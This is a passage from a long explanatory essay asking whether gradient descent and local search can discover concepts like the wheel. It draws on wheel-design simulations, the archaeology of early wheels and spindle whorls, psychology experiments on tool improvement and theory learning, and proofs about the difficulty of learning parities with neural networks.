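Ben Wiener wrote a much simpler program that leaves open what the simulation assumes. His post *Reinventing the Wheel* describes a wheel as a polygon with twenty corners around a hub. The distances from the hub to the corners are adjustable and start at random values. A simulated car accelerates for a thousand time steps under a constant torque (turning force), pivoting on whichever corner is lowest. Gradient descent then changes the distances to increase the car's final speed.

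Before each test the program divides all twenty distances by their average. Without this step, the car could gain speed just by having a smaller wheel, because at constant torque a smaller wheel pushes the car harder. The division also helps with corners so short that they never touch the ground. Lengthening one of these would otherwise have no effect on the speed, which would leave gradient descent on a plateau. With the division, a longer corner raises the average, which makes all the other distances slightly shorter. The car then goes a little faster, so gradient descent can fill in the dents.

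Wiener writes that the best shape is "probably a circle" and shows an animation of the changing wheel, but he gives no final distances or speed. The closest his program could come to a circle is a regular polygon with twenty sides.

A master's thesis from James's group, *Computational synthesis of wheel-based mechanisms via shape and topology optimization* (Kelley, 2021), gives a clearer result. It used a gradient-based method to find the shape that takes the least work to roll. The method produced approximately a circle on flat ground and approximately an ellipse on wavy ground, and both results agreed with a mathematical solution. The best shape therefore depended on the ground, which a person had specified as part of the problem.

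If a wheel's hub doesn't have to stay steady, the circle is not the only shape that can roll at a constant height. The nineteenth-century engineer Franz Reuleaux showed that other shapes also work, such as a triangle with bulging sides that is equally wide in every direction. In *Reinventing the Wheel* (2005), Bongard and Lipson searched for shapes that roll at a constant height, without requiring a steady hub. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates candidates and selects among them. It found the circle and several of the other shapes in less than an hour, and the way Bongard and Lipson encoded the shapes influenced which ones it found.

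They say that the other shapes can also serve as wheels. These shapes do work as rollers under a plank, but the centre of a bulging triangle rises and falls as it rolls, so a cart with its axle there would bounce. Wiener had already made most of the change from a roller to a wheel by supplying a hub and measuring every distance from it.

Engineers can leave more of the design open than either Wiener or the 2024 simulation did. Kelley also optimised the shape of the wheel and the structure of a wheelbarrow at the same time. *Computational synthesis of wheeled vehicles via multi-layer topology optimization* (James, Kelley and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for designing vehicles with several moving parts. It is a step toward "black box" design, in which people specify only the materials and the job to be done, and the program works out the structure. But the engineers had already decided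 that the vehicle would have a wheel. Their equations have one layer for the wheel and another for the barrow, with springs to represent the contact between them, and the variables include the location of the axle and the lengths of the spokes.

### Which sense of discovery?

Wiener's program and the simulation by Alacoque and colleagues both discover something in the weakest sense, by optimising within a description that people supplied. Wiener's program only had to find that the twenty distances should be equal. The simulation had more to find, with more than a million numbers to adjust. The load's distance from the centre line gave the axle's radius in the force formula, but no number stood for the width of a wheel, and the shape of the wood had to come from the densities of the small cubes. In both cases, people who already knew about wheels did part of the inventing when they wrote the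 description.

Neither program formed an internal representation of a wheel. They contain no neural network and adjust the wheel itself, so a run produces one design and nothing that could recognise or use another wheel. If the cart became twice as heavy, the simulation would have to carve a new wheelset from a new roller. A person who understood the axle could make it thicker, or apply the same idea to a pulley. The explicit concept, which is the strongest sense of discovery, came from the researchers, who looked at a million densities and recognised an axle with two wheels.

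## Did people reason their way to the wheel?

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that people reach concepts such as the wheel by reasoning. If they got there by trying small changes and keeping the ones that worked, human invention is itself a local search, and the wheel can't be an example of what local search misses. Nobody recorded the invention, so archaeologists have to infer how it happened from a few objects, and psychologists have to watch people improve or learn something else.

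### The earliest wheels

The oldest known models of wheeled vehicles are drinking mugs, according to Alacoque and colleagues. Archaeologists have dug up more than 150 clay wagons in the Carpathian region of eastern Europe, each with four wheels and a big loop handle at one end. The people who made them belonged to the Boleráz culture, which formed no later than 3600 BC. Alacoque and colleagues think that the mugs represent wheeled baskets in which copper miners moved ore, and that miners in the Carpathians invented the wheel as early as 3900 BC.

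Their evidence is the design of the mugs. Each pair of wheels forms a single piece with its axle, which makes a cart hard to steer, but miners could dig straight passages. The mugs show no yokes or harness, which fits carts that people pushed through tunnels too narrow for animals. Grooves on the sides of some mugs look like basketwork. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a potter had little reason to model a harness on a mug. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* (Yashuv and Grosman, 2024) reports that most researchers instead believe wheeled vehicles developed from sledges that animals pulled on farms. These vehicles appeared in the Near East, the Balkans and the rest of Europe at about the same time, between roughly 4000 and 3000 BC.

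The oldest surviving wheel from a vehicle comes from the Ljubljana Marshes in Slovenia and is between 5,100 and 5,350 years old. It has a square hole in the middle, so the axle must have turned with it.

The miners' hypothesis also assumes that wheels developed from rollers, which some historians doubt. There are reports of rollers from ancient Assyria and pre-colonial Fiji, and modern experimenters have moved huge stones on them, but Alacoque and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of rollers in the Carpathians. According to one popular theory, narrow sledges wore grooves into the rollers beneath them, and the grooved rollers became the first axles. Bulliet, one of the paper's three authors, pointed out in an earlier book that no archaeological find supports this theory.

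Potters in Mesoamerica put wheels on clay animals, such as a dog from the eighth century AD, but archaeologists have found no carts there from before the Europeans arrived. The potters evidently had the concept of a wheel, but they had no good use for it in transport because they had no horses or oxen. They almost certainly invented it independently of anyone in Europe or Asia. If people invented the wheel at least twice, inventing it can't have depended on a single stroke of extraordinary luck.

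### Small steps and jumps

If wheels did come from rollers, only some of the steps look gradual. The clearest is the axle getting narrower, as the roller simulation showed. Alacoque and colleagues mention further benefits of a narrower axle that they left out of their program. Grease in a groove doesn't rub off on the ground, and a roller with a thin middle is lighter to carry.

The change from free rollers to sockets looks like a jump, because a roller either stays behind or comes along with the load, with no stage in between. Sockets added friction, but miners would have gained a lot at once. They no longer had to carry rollers to the front or straighten ones that had slipped out of line. Since nobody needed to get past the load, it could fill the width of the tunnel, which meant fewer trips and less digging.

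This greatly changed how the cart worked but may have needed little new carpentry. Someone who fixed pegs under a load just to keep the rollers straight could have made a crude socket without planning to.

A wheel that turns on its axle needs a round hole, a round axle end and a pin or peg to stop it from sliding off. A round hole without a pin is worse than no change, because the wheel falls off. But the Ljubljana wheel suggests that the change from wheels fixed to their axles to wheels that turn on them was smaller than it seems. Its square hole shows that carpenters were already making wheels and axles as separate pieces when the two still turned together. The surviving objects don't show whether carpenters planned the next step or a joint worked loose and made a cart easier to steer.

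### A wheel and axle before the cart

A jump is also easier if one of the parts already exists for another purpose. Yashuv and Grosman argue that people had been using the principle of the wheel and axle for thousands of years to spin thread with a spindle and whorl. The spindle is a stick that twists fibres as it turns, and the whorl is a weight on the stick that keeps it turning longer.

At Nahal Ein-Gev II, a 12,000-year-old village near the Sea of Galilee, excavators found 113 pebbles that the villagers had drilled or started to drill, probably to make spindle whorls. The pebbles weigh nine grams on average. In all but one of the finished pebbles that Yashuv and Grosman measured, the hole goes through or very near the centre of mass. A fishing weight or loom weight would hang better from a hole near its edge, the pebbles are much too light for mace heads, and most are too rough for beads.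 Yonit Kristal, an expert in traditional crafts, spun flax with replicas. Irregular pebbles worked as long as the hole was central, so a whorl had to be balanced but didn't have to be round. Yashuv and Grosman did not examine the pebbles for traces of wear, so their use is not certain.

The archaeologist Gordon Childe called spinning and drilling partial rotary motion, and distinguished them from the motion of a true wheel, a disc with bearings that let it spin freely. A whorl sits tightly on its spindle and the two turn together, like a wheelset, but they carry no load and don't turn in a socket. If the roller theory is right, people still had to add the bearing.

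Yashuv and Grosman describe this kind of invention as recombination. In their account, people made the potter's wheel and the cart by adding a rotating mechanism to something they already used. The enzyme ATP synthase seems to have formed similarly. Whether recombination counts as a small step depends on the representation. Putting wheels on a sledge is a large change to the sledge, but only one step for someone who thinks in terms of known devices and tries them in pairs.

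No find connects the spinners with the first cart-makers. Drilled pebbles of this kind are rare in the centuries after Nahal Ein-Gev II and become common again only after farmers had begun to make pottery, though people may have used wooden whorls that have since rotted. If the pebbles were whorls, people had a wheel and axle of a sort for about six thousand years before anyone is known to have used one to carry a load. That is a long delay for an idea that someone could have reasoned out quickly, but it is less surprising if, for most of that time, people had no animals to pull carts and no level ground to run them on.

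### Improving a wheel without understanding it

An experiment can test how much people understand a device they are improving, which we can't learn from old wheels. Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi (2019) ran one to test the "cultural niche" hypothesis, which holds that tools such as bows became so good because each generation copied what worked and kept small improvements, often without knowing why they helped.

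The device was a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions, which gives 20,736 possible wheels. French students worked in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next student in the chain saw the last two attempts and their speeds.

Only two properties affect the wheel's speed. A wheel with its weights close to the axle is easier to set spinning. A wheel with its centre of mass above the axle and toward the downhill side gets a better start, but moving weights outward to put it there makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best wheel is a compromise. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that neither would be. Random guessing would get about 3.3 right.

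The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students' final attempts to 145.7 for the fifth students'. The fastest possible wheel reaches about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the remaining possible improvement. Understanding scores barely changed, from 4.60 out of ten for the first students to 4.47 for the fifth. There were too few chains to estimate this change precisely, and the results are compatible with a decline or with a rise of about a quarter of a point per student, or one point over the chain. Even so, the fifth students still got more than half the questions wrong when their wheels were close to the best design.

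In fourteen more chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next student, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Understanding was slightly better by the end of these chains, but not by enough to conclude that the theories helped. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both properties. Fifteen got one about keeping the weights close to the axle, seventeen got one about the centre of mass, and eighteen got an irrelevant one.

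The incomplete theories narrowed the search. Students who had read that the weights should be close to the centre mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on questions about that property and worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students given the other incomplete theory showed the opposite pattern. The theories may have biased students' understanding by limiting what they tried, because students with no theory who happened to build only balanced wheels showed a similar bias. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out in this two-property problem, but understanding one property better would hardly make up for overlooking dozens of others.

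The experiment is clearly limited as evidence about invention, because the students could only adjust a wheel that someone else had designed. They couldn't add a spoke or replace the wheel with a sledge. They were optimising within a supplied description, which is discovery in the weakest sense. The task also had few dimensions, which made good designs easier to find by trial and error. Derex and colleagues regard the simplicity as a strength, because a real bow would be even harder to understand.

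The students also didn't explore at random, a point that the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin raised as an objection and that Derex and colleagues make themselves. Their wheels tended to have the centre of mass either on the axle or in the quadrant where it helps. A chain had only 25 attempts at a problem with 20,736 possible answers, so the students' intuitions probably mattered a great deal. Those intuitions may have come from a sense of how objects move that the students couldn't apply to pictures of wheels. A student who doesn't understand a wheel can still make large changes to it, so the experiment is better evidence that explicit reasoning is unnecessary than that improvement happens in small steps.

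The flat understanding score may not generalize either. The psychologist François Osiurak argues that people improve tools through technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects will act on one another. In 2021 he and his colleagues published a partial replication in which the students' understanding increased along with the wheel's performance. In the same year, Harris, Boyd and Wood reported that Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania understood some but not all of the mechanics of their bows. The evidence suggests that a device can improve well beyond what its makers understand, but it doesn't show that understanding contributes nothing.

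### Random changes to a theory

Psychologists have the same argument about ideas that have no physical parts. A child playing with identical-looking metal blocks may notice that some pairs stick together and others don't. To explain this, she needs the concept of a magnet. But "magnet" means little without a law about what magnets do, and she can't state the law without the concept.

*Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought* (Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2012) describes a program that escapes this circle by changing its theory at random. A theory is a set of logical laws, such as "X interacts with Y if X is an f and Y is a g". At first f and g are blank labels. The program looks for the best way to assign them to the objects, and if the law then explains the observations well, the labels have in effect become concepts.

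The program scores each theory T on the data D with Bayes' rule:

score(T) = P(D | T) × P(T)

The first factor is high if the theory makes the observations likely, and the second is higher for simpler theories. At each step the program makes a random change, such as adding or deleting a law or replacing one label with another. It always accepts the new theory, T′, if the score improves. If the score gets worse, it may accept T′ anyway. Leaving out a correction for how easily each theory leads to the other, the probability of acceptance is

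min(1, [score(T′) / score(T)]ᵏ)

The power k increases slowly during the run. With k = 1, the program accepts a theory half as good as the current one 50% of the time, but with k = 5 it does so only 3% of the time. It therefore explores freely at first and becomes more conservative later. The search is local or nearly so, because one change can in principle lead to any theory but is much more likely to lead to a similar one. Unlike evolution by strict improvement, the program can pass through worse theories to reach a better one.

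One test had ten objects: three magnets, five pieces of magnetic metal and two objects that did nothing. The program usually began with a single law that put the magnets and the metal in one class and had everything in that class interact. This law wrongly predicts that the pieces of metal will stick to each other, so it gets ten of the 45 possible pairs wrong. Later the program split the class in two and added the laws that the new distinction required. Of 70 runs, 50 reached the correct theory or an equivalent one within 1,600 steps. When there were only one or two pieces of metal, the single-law theory made at most one mistake, and the program often kept it.

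In a second test, the program had to find two missing laws about categories, such as "if a canary is a bird and birds can breathe, a canary can breathe". It found both in 52 of 60 runs. In both tests, a single run stayed on one theory for a long time and then jumped to a better one, while the average over many runs rose smoothly. So a smooth average among children wouldn't show that any individual child learns smoothly.

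These results show that random local changes can produce new concepts together with the laws that define them. But Ullman and colleagues gave the program templates for laws of generally useful forms, and found these crucial for finishing in a reasonable time. Both laws in the category test fit the same template. Ullman and colleagues suggest that a learner could acquire templates by generalising from earlier successes, but their program did not do this. In a later review, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2020) consider another source of help, a starting library of ideas about objects, agents, space and time that evolution built into infants.

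Ullman and colleagues did not think that gradient descent could do the same job. They argued that a small change to a network's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly, whereas a small change to a law can ruin a theory, and there is no slope to show which change would help. They could not imagine a gradient-based machine replacing scientists, or children learning by smooth descent. So even if people do find concepts by local search, it doesn't follow that gradient descent can. On this account, human search depends on working with explicit laws and being able to recover from bad steps.

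### Knowing what an answer must do

Laura Schulz, who studies how children learn, thinks random changes would take far too long. In *Imagination and the generation of new ideas*, Magid, Sheskin and Schulz describe a four-year-old who heard a pilot ask passengers to turn off their phones. The girl explained at once that the plane is too noisy during takeoff to hear a phone. Her answer was wrong, but it would have explained the rule if it had been true. Random changes to what she knew about planes and phones would mostly have produced ideas that don't explain the rule, such as that planes are bigger than phones.

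Magid and colleagues propose that people know what an answer has to do before they have one. The girl was looking for some way in which phones and planes don't go together, so she never had to consider their relative sizes. Even the first word of a question narrows the search, since "where" calls for a place and "when" for a time. In Ullman's model, the data affect whether the program keeps an idea, but the question doesn't affect which ideas it tries.

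To test this, they showed four- to six-year-olds a machine that could make a ball glide across a screen or make it vanish and reappear in the opposite corner. The controls had one part that moved smoothly and one that fitted in either of two places. A hidden computer produced the effects, so there was no right answer, and the children had no evidence about which part did what. They still tended to choose the smooth part for the smooth effect and the two-position part for the jump.

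The children may just have matched things that seemed alike. In the debate *Theories, imagination, and the generation of new ideas* (Ullman and Schulz, 2015), Schulz described a follow-up in which the task was to get from a smoothly moving picture to a smoothly changing sound. Going from sight to sound is itself an abrupt change, and the children's choices shifted as she had predicted. But in both experiments the children chose from options that adults had given them, so the results show that children can use the form of a problem to judge candidate answers and only suggest that they use it to come up with answers. Magid and colleagues also offer no program that does what they describe.

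According to the transcript from MIT OpenCourseWare, Ullman conceded that starting afresh with a blind search of an infinite space for every problem would not work. He offered four ways to improve the search:

- People may reject a great many bad ideas without being aware of it. Steve Piantadosi had used graphics chips to test something like a million proposals a second.
- A learner can change the part of a theory that a new observation contradicts and leave the rest alone.
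- A learner can save a useful piece and reuse it whole. A program by Eyal Dechter and colleagues that designed logic circuits did this, so designs that had once been too long to find came within reach.
- Old examples can define a small space for a new problem. Ullman had a simple program recombine words from existing film titles, and the audience often couldn't tell its suggestions for new films from people's.

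Schulz accepted that the first might be true but saw no evidence for it yet. She liked the others but thought they still made too little use of the question. For instance, she had asked the audience how manufacturers get the stripes onto peppermints. A good wrong answer is that something swings over the sweets like a pendulum. Examples of other sweets wouldn't suggest this, but a pendulum would at least produce a regular pattern.

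The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Schulz called her proposal a friendly amendment and was happy for random search to take over once the goal had narrowed the space enough. Ullman and colleagues had written in 2012 that their program explores less deliberately than children and scientists do. Psychologists later modelled how 7- to 10-year-olds solve a physical puzzle, and their best model was also a mixture. In it, children test a few ideas, some built from formal rules and others prompted by conspicuous features of the puzzle. This model did better than random sampling.

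The same mixture would explain the socket. A miner who was tired of carrying rollers to the front of the load knew that a solution had to keep the rollers underneath it. That requirement rules out most changes to a sledge before anyone tries them, and trial and error with pegs and notches could then have produced a design that worked. Gradient descent has only part of this advantage. It doesn't waste time on random proposals as Ullman's program does, but the slope guides it only to nearby designs, and a requirement such as "keep the roller under the load" describes a solution that may be far from the current one.

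## What if all the constraints must be met at once?

Some designs, such as a wheel that turns on its axle, are of little use until all their parts are in place. Sceptics suspect that many concepts are like this. If a candidate with all but one of the required properties is no better than one with none, a search that keeps only improvements won't find any until all the properties are present.

Computer scientists have found constraint satisfaction problems on which gradient descent provably fails, and others on which local search does better than systematic search. The outcome depends largely on whether a partly correct answer scores better than an entirely wrong one.

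### Nearly right and far from the answer

The exclusive-or of two bits, written a ⊕ b, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With more bits, it is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Suppose four bits have to satisfy four equations:

1. a ⊕ b = 1
2. b ⊕ c = 1
3. c ⊕ d = 1
4. a ⊕ b ⊕ c = 0

Elimination solves such a system by adding equations, which here means taking the exclusive-or of the left sides and of the right sides. A bit that appears in both equations cancels, because a ⊕ a = 0. Adding equation 1 to equation 4 leaves c = 1. Equation 2 then gives b = 0, equation 1 gives a = 1 and equation 3 gives d = 0, so the only solution is 1010.

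The candidate 0101 satisfies three of the four equations, yet all four of its bits are wrong. Changing bit a gives 1101, which also satisfies three equations, and changing any other single bit of either candidate lowers the count. A local search that changes one bit at a time and never accepts a lower count would go back and forth between these two candidates forever.

The gap is much wider for 100 bits with the same pattern, where each bit must differ from the next and the exclusive-or of the first three must be 0. One candidate satisfies 99 of the 100 equations but has all 100 bits wrong. Elimination solves this system easily because it only combines exact equations and doesn't depend on how many of them a candidate satisfies. For 100 unknowns, it needs at most about a million elementary steps.

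### Finding a hidden parity

Learning from examples can pose this problem. Suppose someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits, then labels each string 1 if the number of ones at those positions is odd and 0 if it is even. The label is the parity of the chosen bits. The learner has to work out from the labeled strings which positions were chosen.

Let a be 1 if the first position is secret and 0 otherwise, and let b, c and d do the same for the second, third and fourth. The string 1100 with the label 1 then means that a ⊕ b = 1. The strings 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1110, with the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0, give the four equations above, so the secret positions are the first and third. The wrong candidate, 0101, picks the second and fourth positions, and it gets three of the four labels right without including either correct position.

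Abbe and Sandon note in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that elimination needs only slightly more random examples than there are bits. With 100 bits, it needs about 102 examples on average, and 110 examples settle the answer more than 999 times in 1,000.

They also trained a neural network on the problem, using 1,000 pictures of a 13 × 13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half. They labeled each picture by whether its number of black squares was odd or even. After 80 passes through the data, the network classified the training pictures well but did no better than guessing on new ones. Elimination would have found the rule from about 171 pictures.

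The network was able to fit many constraints at the same time. It failed to find the one rule behind them.

The comparison is a little unfair, because anyone who uses elimination already knows that the label is a parity and only has to find the positions, which is discovery only in the weakest sense. People also had to invent elimination. A version for ordinary equations appears in *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese text about 2,000 years old. But missing information doesn't fully explain the network's failure, because gradient descent still has trouble when researchers design the network with parities in mind.

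### Why the slope vanishes

The reason is easiest to see if we write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. The parity of two bits is then their product, x₁x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Parity x₁x₂ | x₁ × parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The last column averages zero, so x₁ alone gives no information about the label. The same is true of x₂. If a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its loss is half the average squared error, the slope of the loss is w₁ with respect to w₁ and w₂ with respect to w₂. Gradient descent therefore shrinks both weights toward zero, and the model ends up predicting 0 for every input.

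Adding the product x₁x₂ to the model as a third input would solve the problem, because gradient descent could then move its weight straight to the right value, but whoever added it would have supplied the answer. With 100 bits and ten secret positions, a model with one input for every possible choice of ten positions would need about 1.7 × 10¹³ weights.

Larger parities behave in the same way. If we multiply two of them, every bit that appears in both cancels out, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. This leaves the product of the bits that appear in only one of them, which averages zero unless the two parities are identical. So a guess with nine of the ten correct positions and one wrong one agrees with the label exactly half the time, the same as a guess with ten wrong positions.

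This is a serious obstacle for statistical query algorithms, which receive only averages. Suppose the averages are accurate to within 0.1. The squares of a query's correlations with all the different parities add up to at most 1, so a query can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most 100 of them. If each query rules out at most 100 parities, ruling out 1.7 × 10¹³ takes at least 1.7 × 10¹¹ queries. The computer scientist Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that such algorithms can't learn parities efficiently. For k secret positions among n, the number of queries grows on the order of nᵏ, according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022).

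The data contain plenty of information. Each label can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities, and 44 halvings reduce 1.7 × 10¹³ possibilities to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that averages can miss constraints in individual examples, and elimination works because it uses each example exactly.

A gradient is also an average over the data. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent fails on randomly chosen parities if each step averages over all possible inputs and tiny random noise disturbs the weights. When the inputs have n bits and n is large enough, no network of polynomial size learns such a parity in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights. With 1,000 bits, that would be about 10³⁰ steps. This holds even when the noise is so small that the same amount in the labels wouldn't hinder Gaussian elimination.

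### When some labels are wrong

A higher rate of wrong labels does stop elimination. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sum of 50 equations is wrong 49.7% of the time, which makes it nearly useless. One could pick 100 examples at random and hope that all their labels are correct, which happens about once in 170 attempts. With 1,000 bits and 1,000 examples, that falls to about once in 10²² attempts.

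Better methods exist, but none is fast. *From Approximation to Emergence* cites an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially but faster than any polynomial. Researchers believe that when only k positions matter, even a little noise makes the problem require on the order of nᵏ steps, or a similar power of n. Barak and colleagues note that several cryptographic schemes depend on this belief.

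Nobody knows an efficient way to learn noisy parity, so it isn't an example of something that deliberate reasoning can do and gradient descent can't. The sceptic's case depends on the noiseless version, in which the equations are exact and stay exact when combined.

### A network built to imitate any learner

Gradient descent can learn even noiseless parity. Abbe and Sandon also proved that it can match any efficient learning algorithm if each step uses a single example instead of an average and training starts from the right network. That network doesn't have to contain the answer.

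The network they designed has a memory and a computing part. Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight. The computing part is a logic circuit of units whose output is constant when the input is above 1.5 or below -1.5. The inputs to these units always fall in those flat ranges, so the slopes are zero and training never changes the circuit. When the network gives a wrong answer, the error produces a slope for the memory weights, and with the right step size a single step reverses a weight's sign. The circuit controls which memory bits change by blocking the slope for all the others.

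A correct answer would produce no gradient, so the network couldn't store anything. The network therefore guesses the label at random and outputs the opposite of its guess. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the gradient step writes the example and its label into memory. The network learns from about half the examples it sees, so it needs roughly twice as many as the algorithm it imitates.

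A network that changes only through gradient steps can carry out elimination. To learn a parity of 100 bits, it stores up to 100 strings and their labels, which takes 10,100 bits of memory, and keeps a count of them. After about 200 examples, it can express any new string as a combination of stored strings and combine their labels in the same way to get the new string's label.

In this construction, gradient descent only writes to memory. Abbe and Sandon put the learning algorithm into the circuit themselves. Engineers normally start a network with random weights, so it contains no such circuit, and the proof gives no reason to think training would build one. Abbe and Sandon believe that gradient descent from a random start can't learn parities efficiently, and they see no obvious practical reason to use their network instead of an ordinary learning algorithm. Averaging over large batches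 breaks the method, because it mixes the details of different examples.

The theorem does show that nobody can prove gradient descent fails on a learnable task merely from the fact that it takes small steps down a slope. A proof must also assume something about the network, its starting weights or how many examples each step averages.

### Progress behind a flat loss

Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of ordinary network, with random starting weights, on small parities. The strings had 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four secret positions, and the batches had between 1 and 1,024 examples. For every combination of these settings, at least one of four learning rates led to a perfect solution within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials.

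In most runs the loss hardly moved for a long time and then fell quickly, as on the plateaus described earlier. The experiments contradict the idea that the network searched at random until it found the answer. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that began with the same weights but used different examples took similar amounts of time. Widening the network also stopped helping after a point, whereas a random search should keep getting faster as more units search in parallel.

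The network was making progress that the loss didn't show. Suppose there are five bits and the label is x₁x₂. Take one unit that adds up all five bits, each with weight 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let the loss be the negative of the average product of label and output. Over all 32 strings, the slope of the loss is −3/16 for the weights of x₁ and x₂ and +1/16 for the other three. A gradient step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the others.

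This is possible because the unit is active only when most of the bits are +1. Whether most bits are +1 depends slightly on each single bit and on each product of three bits, with the single bits having the larger effect. The unit can't compute the parity on its own, but the positions that matter can already be identified because their slopes differ from those at the other positions. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

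The gap shrinks rapidly as the number of secret positions grows. With 101 bits and ten secret positions, the slope for a relevant weight in the same kind of unit is only about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Reducing the random error in the average to that size would take about 200 trillion examples. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) points out that the network's width doesn't have to grow with the number of bits for this mechanism to work. The mechanism needs more data and time instead.

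When Barak and colleagues write that training works near the computational limit, they mean the limit of about nᵏ for statistical query algorithms, and elimination is far faster than that. Their results also come from small problems, and training times grew faster than expected as n increased. Researchers who want longer strings usually have to hide fewer positions in them. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), for example, tested a training method on strings with two hidden positions among 400, three among 100 and four among 50. Each problem has between about 80,000 and 230,000 possible answers.

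### Staircases

Parities become much easier if the label also depends on simpler combinations of the same bits. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃…x₁₀

Each term adds one bit to the term before it. A five-layer network trained on this function, using strings of 30 bits, learned the whole staircase almost perfectly. An identical network with the same settings, also trained on 30-bit strings, made no progress on the last term alone, although the staircase includes that term.

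The first term makes the difference because the average of the label times x₁ is 1, which creates an immediate slope toward using x₁. Once the network computes x₁, it needs to find only one more bit to get x₁x₂, and so on up the staircase. Someone who tested one bit at a time would need at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 tests, while there are about 30 million ways to choose ten bits out of 30. Measurements during training showed that the network learned the terms in order, although gradient descent doesn't run separate tests.

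*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) measures the difficulty of a function by its largest leap, the greatest number of new bits that the network has to find at once. A leap of k bits takes roughly nᵏ⁻¹ steps, or about n steps if k is 1. With 100 bits and ignoring constant factors, a staircase takes about 100 steps and a lone product of four bits takes about a million. These estimates are less certain than they look. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the claim that ordinary fully connected networks need so many steps is a conjecture, which researchers have proved only under additional assumptions. (Showing a network the intermediate steps of the calculation during training also makes parities much easier.)

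Each stair can add more than one bit. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, analysed functions in which each new term combines a few earlier ones. With 1,024 bits, for instance, the label may contain products of pairs, then products of four bits, then of eight, up to the product of all 1,024. They proved that a network whose depth grows with the number of levels can learn such functions efficiently, one layer at a time; eleven layers are enough in this example. A network of fixed depth can't approximate the function well as the number of bits grows, at least if its units are smooth and its weights stay within certain limits. The parity of all 1,024 bits would be infeasible to learn by itself, but the deeper network can build it from the smaller products.

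Abbe and Sandon think that most tasks with images and sounds are more like staircases than like lone parities. Whether the top left corner of a photograph is sky blue helps to predict whether the scene is outdoors, which helps to predict what objects are in it. A randomly initialised network probably already responds slightly to the colour of the corner, so learning has somewhere to start. Abbe and colleagues similarly mention that a network may detect a car by first detecting wheels and doors.

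However, not everything made of simple parts has a staircase. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) notes that some functions composed of small pieces are so hard to learn from inputs and outputs that cryptography can rely on them. A learner has nothing to build on if none of the pieces affects the output in a way it can detect.

A deliberate learner can also use a staircase that gradient descent may be unable to use. Suppose the label contains the product of all n bits and some slightly smaller products, but none of the small ones at the bottom. An algorithm built to assume that the full product is always present can start there and work down, using at most n tests at each level to find which bit to remove. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent can't learn such functions on networks without a specially designed structure, because it has to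 start from the bottom. Both methods use only averages, so the algorithm's advantage comes from the built-in assumption about where to start.

Staircases and leaps also describe the history of the wheel reasonably well. The axle could have narrowed step by step, but the change from free rollers to sockets was a leap, at least if the force needed to push was all that mattered.

### When the parity is no secret

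Like the proofs about what can evolve, the theorem about statistical queries covers a whole class of functions and doesn't show that any particular parity is hard. But ordinary networks do fail to learn one particular parity, that of the whole string, once the string is moderately long.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that this failure extends beyond the experiments, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs. Such a network can compute a parity of k bits with only k + 1 units. But if it starts from random weights and each training step includes random noise, the number of steps it needs to make meaningful progress grows exponentially with k. This is true of every parity over enough bits, including the parity of the whole string.

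The slope is useful at some weights. For example, it is fairly large when a unit gives every relevant bit the same weight, which is how the five-bit example above started. With random weights, however, the slope is almost always exponentially small, and the noise in training is much larger than the slope. The weights then move almost as if there were no data, and a random walk is extremely unlikely to reach the few places where the slope would help.

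The proof covers much less than the conjecture it supports. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, strings of 3,000 bits, a million training steps and noise of size 1, the theorem applies only if about 2,200 or more positions count toward the parity. In practice, training fails even when only ten of 30 positions count. The proof also assumes that each step averages over all possible strings, and it uses a simplified loss. Shoshani and Shamir have a similar result for the usual squared error, but only for a single unit. They conjecture that parities are hard to learn for a very wide range of networks and when training on individual examples, but this has not been proved.

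In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, simplified models in which each node of a tree multiplies and adds the outputs of the nodes below it. These models can compute parities, but gradient descent can't learn all of those parities efficiently. This difficulty exists even though the loss landscape has no bad valleys. Furman and colleagues proved that from any point that isn't optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without ever going up.

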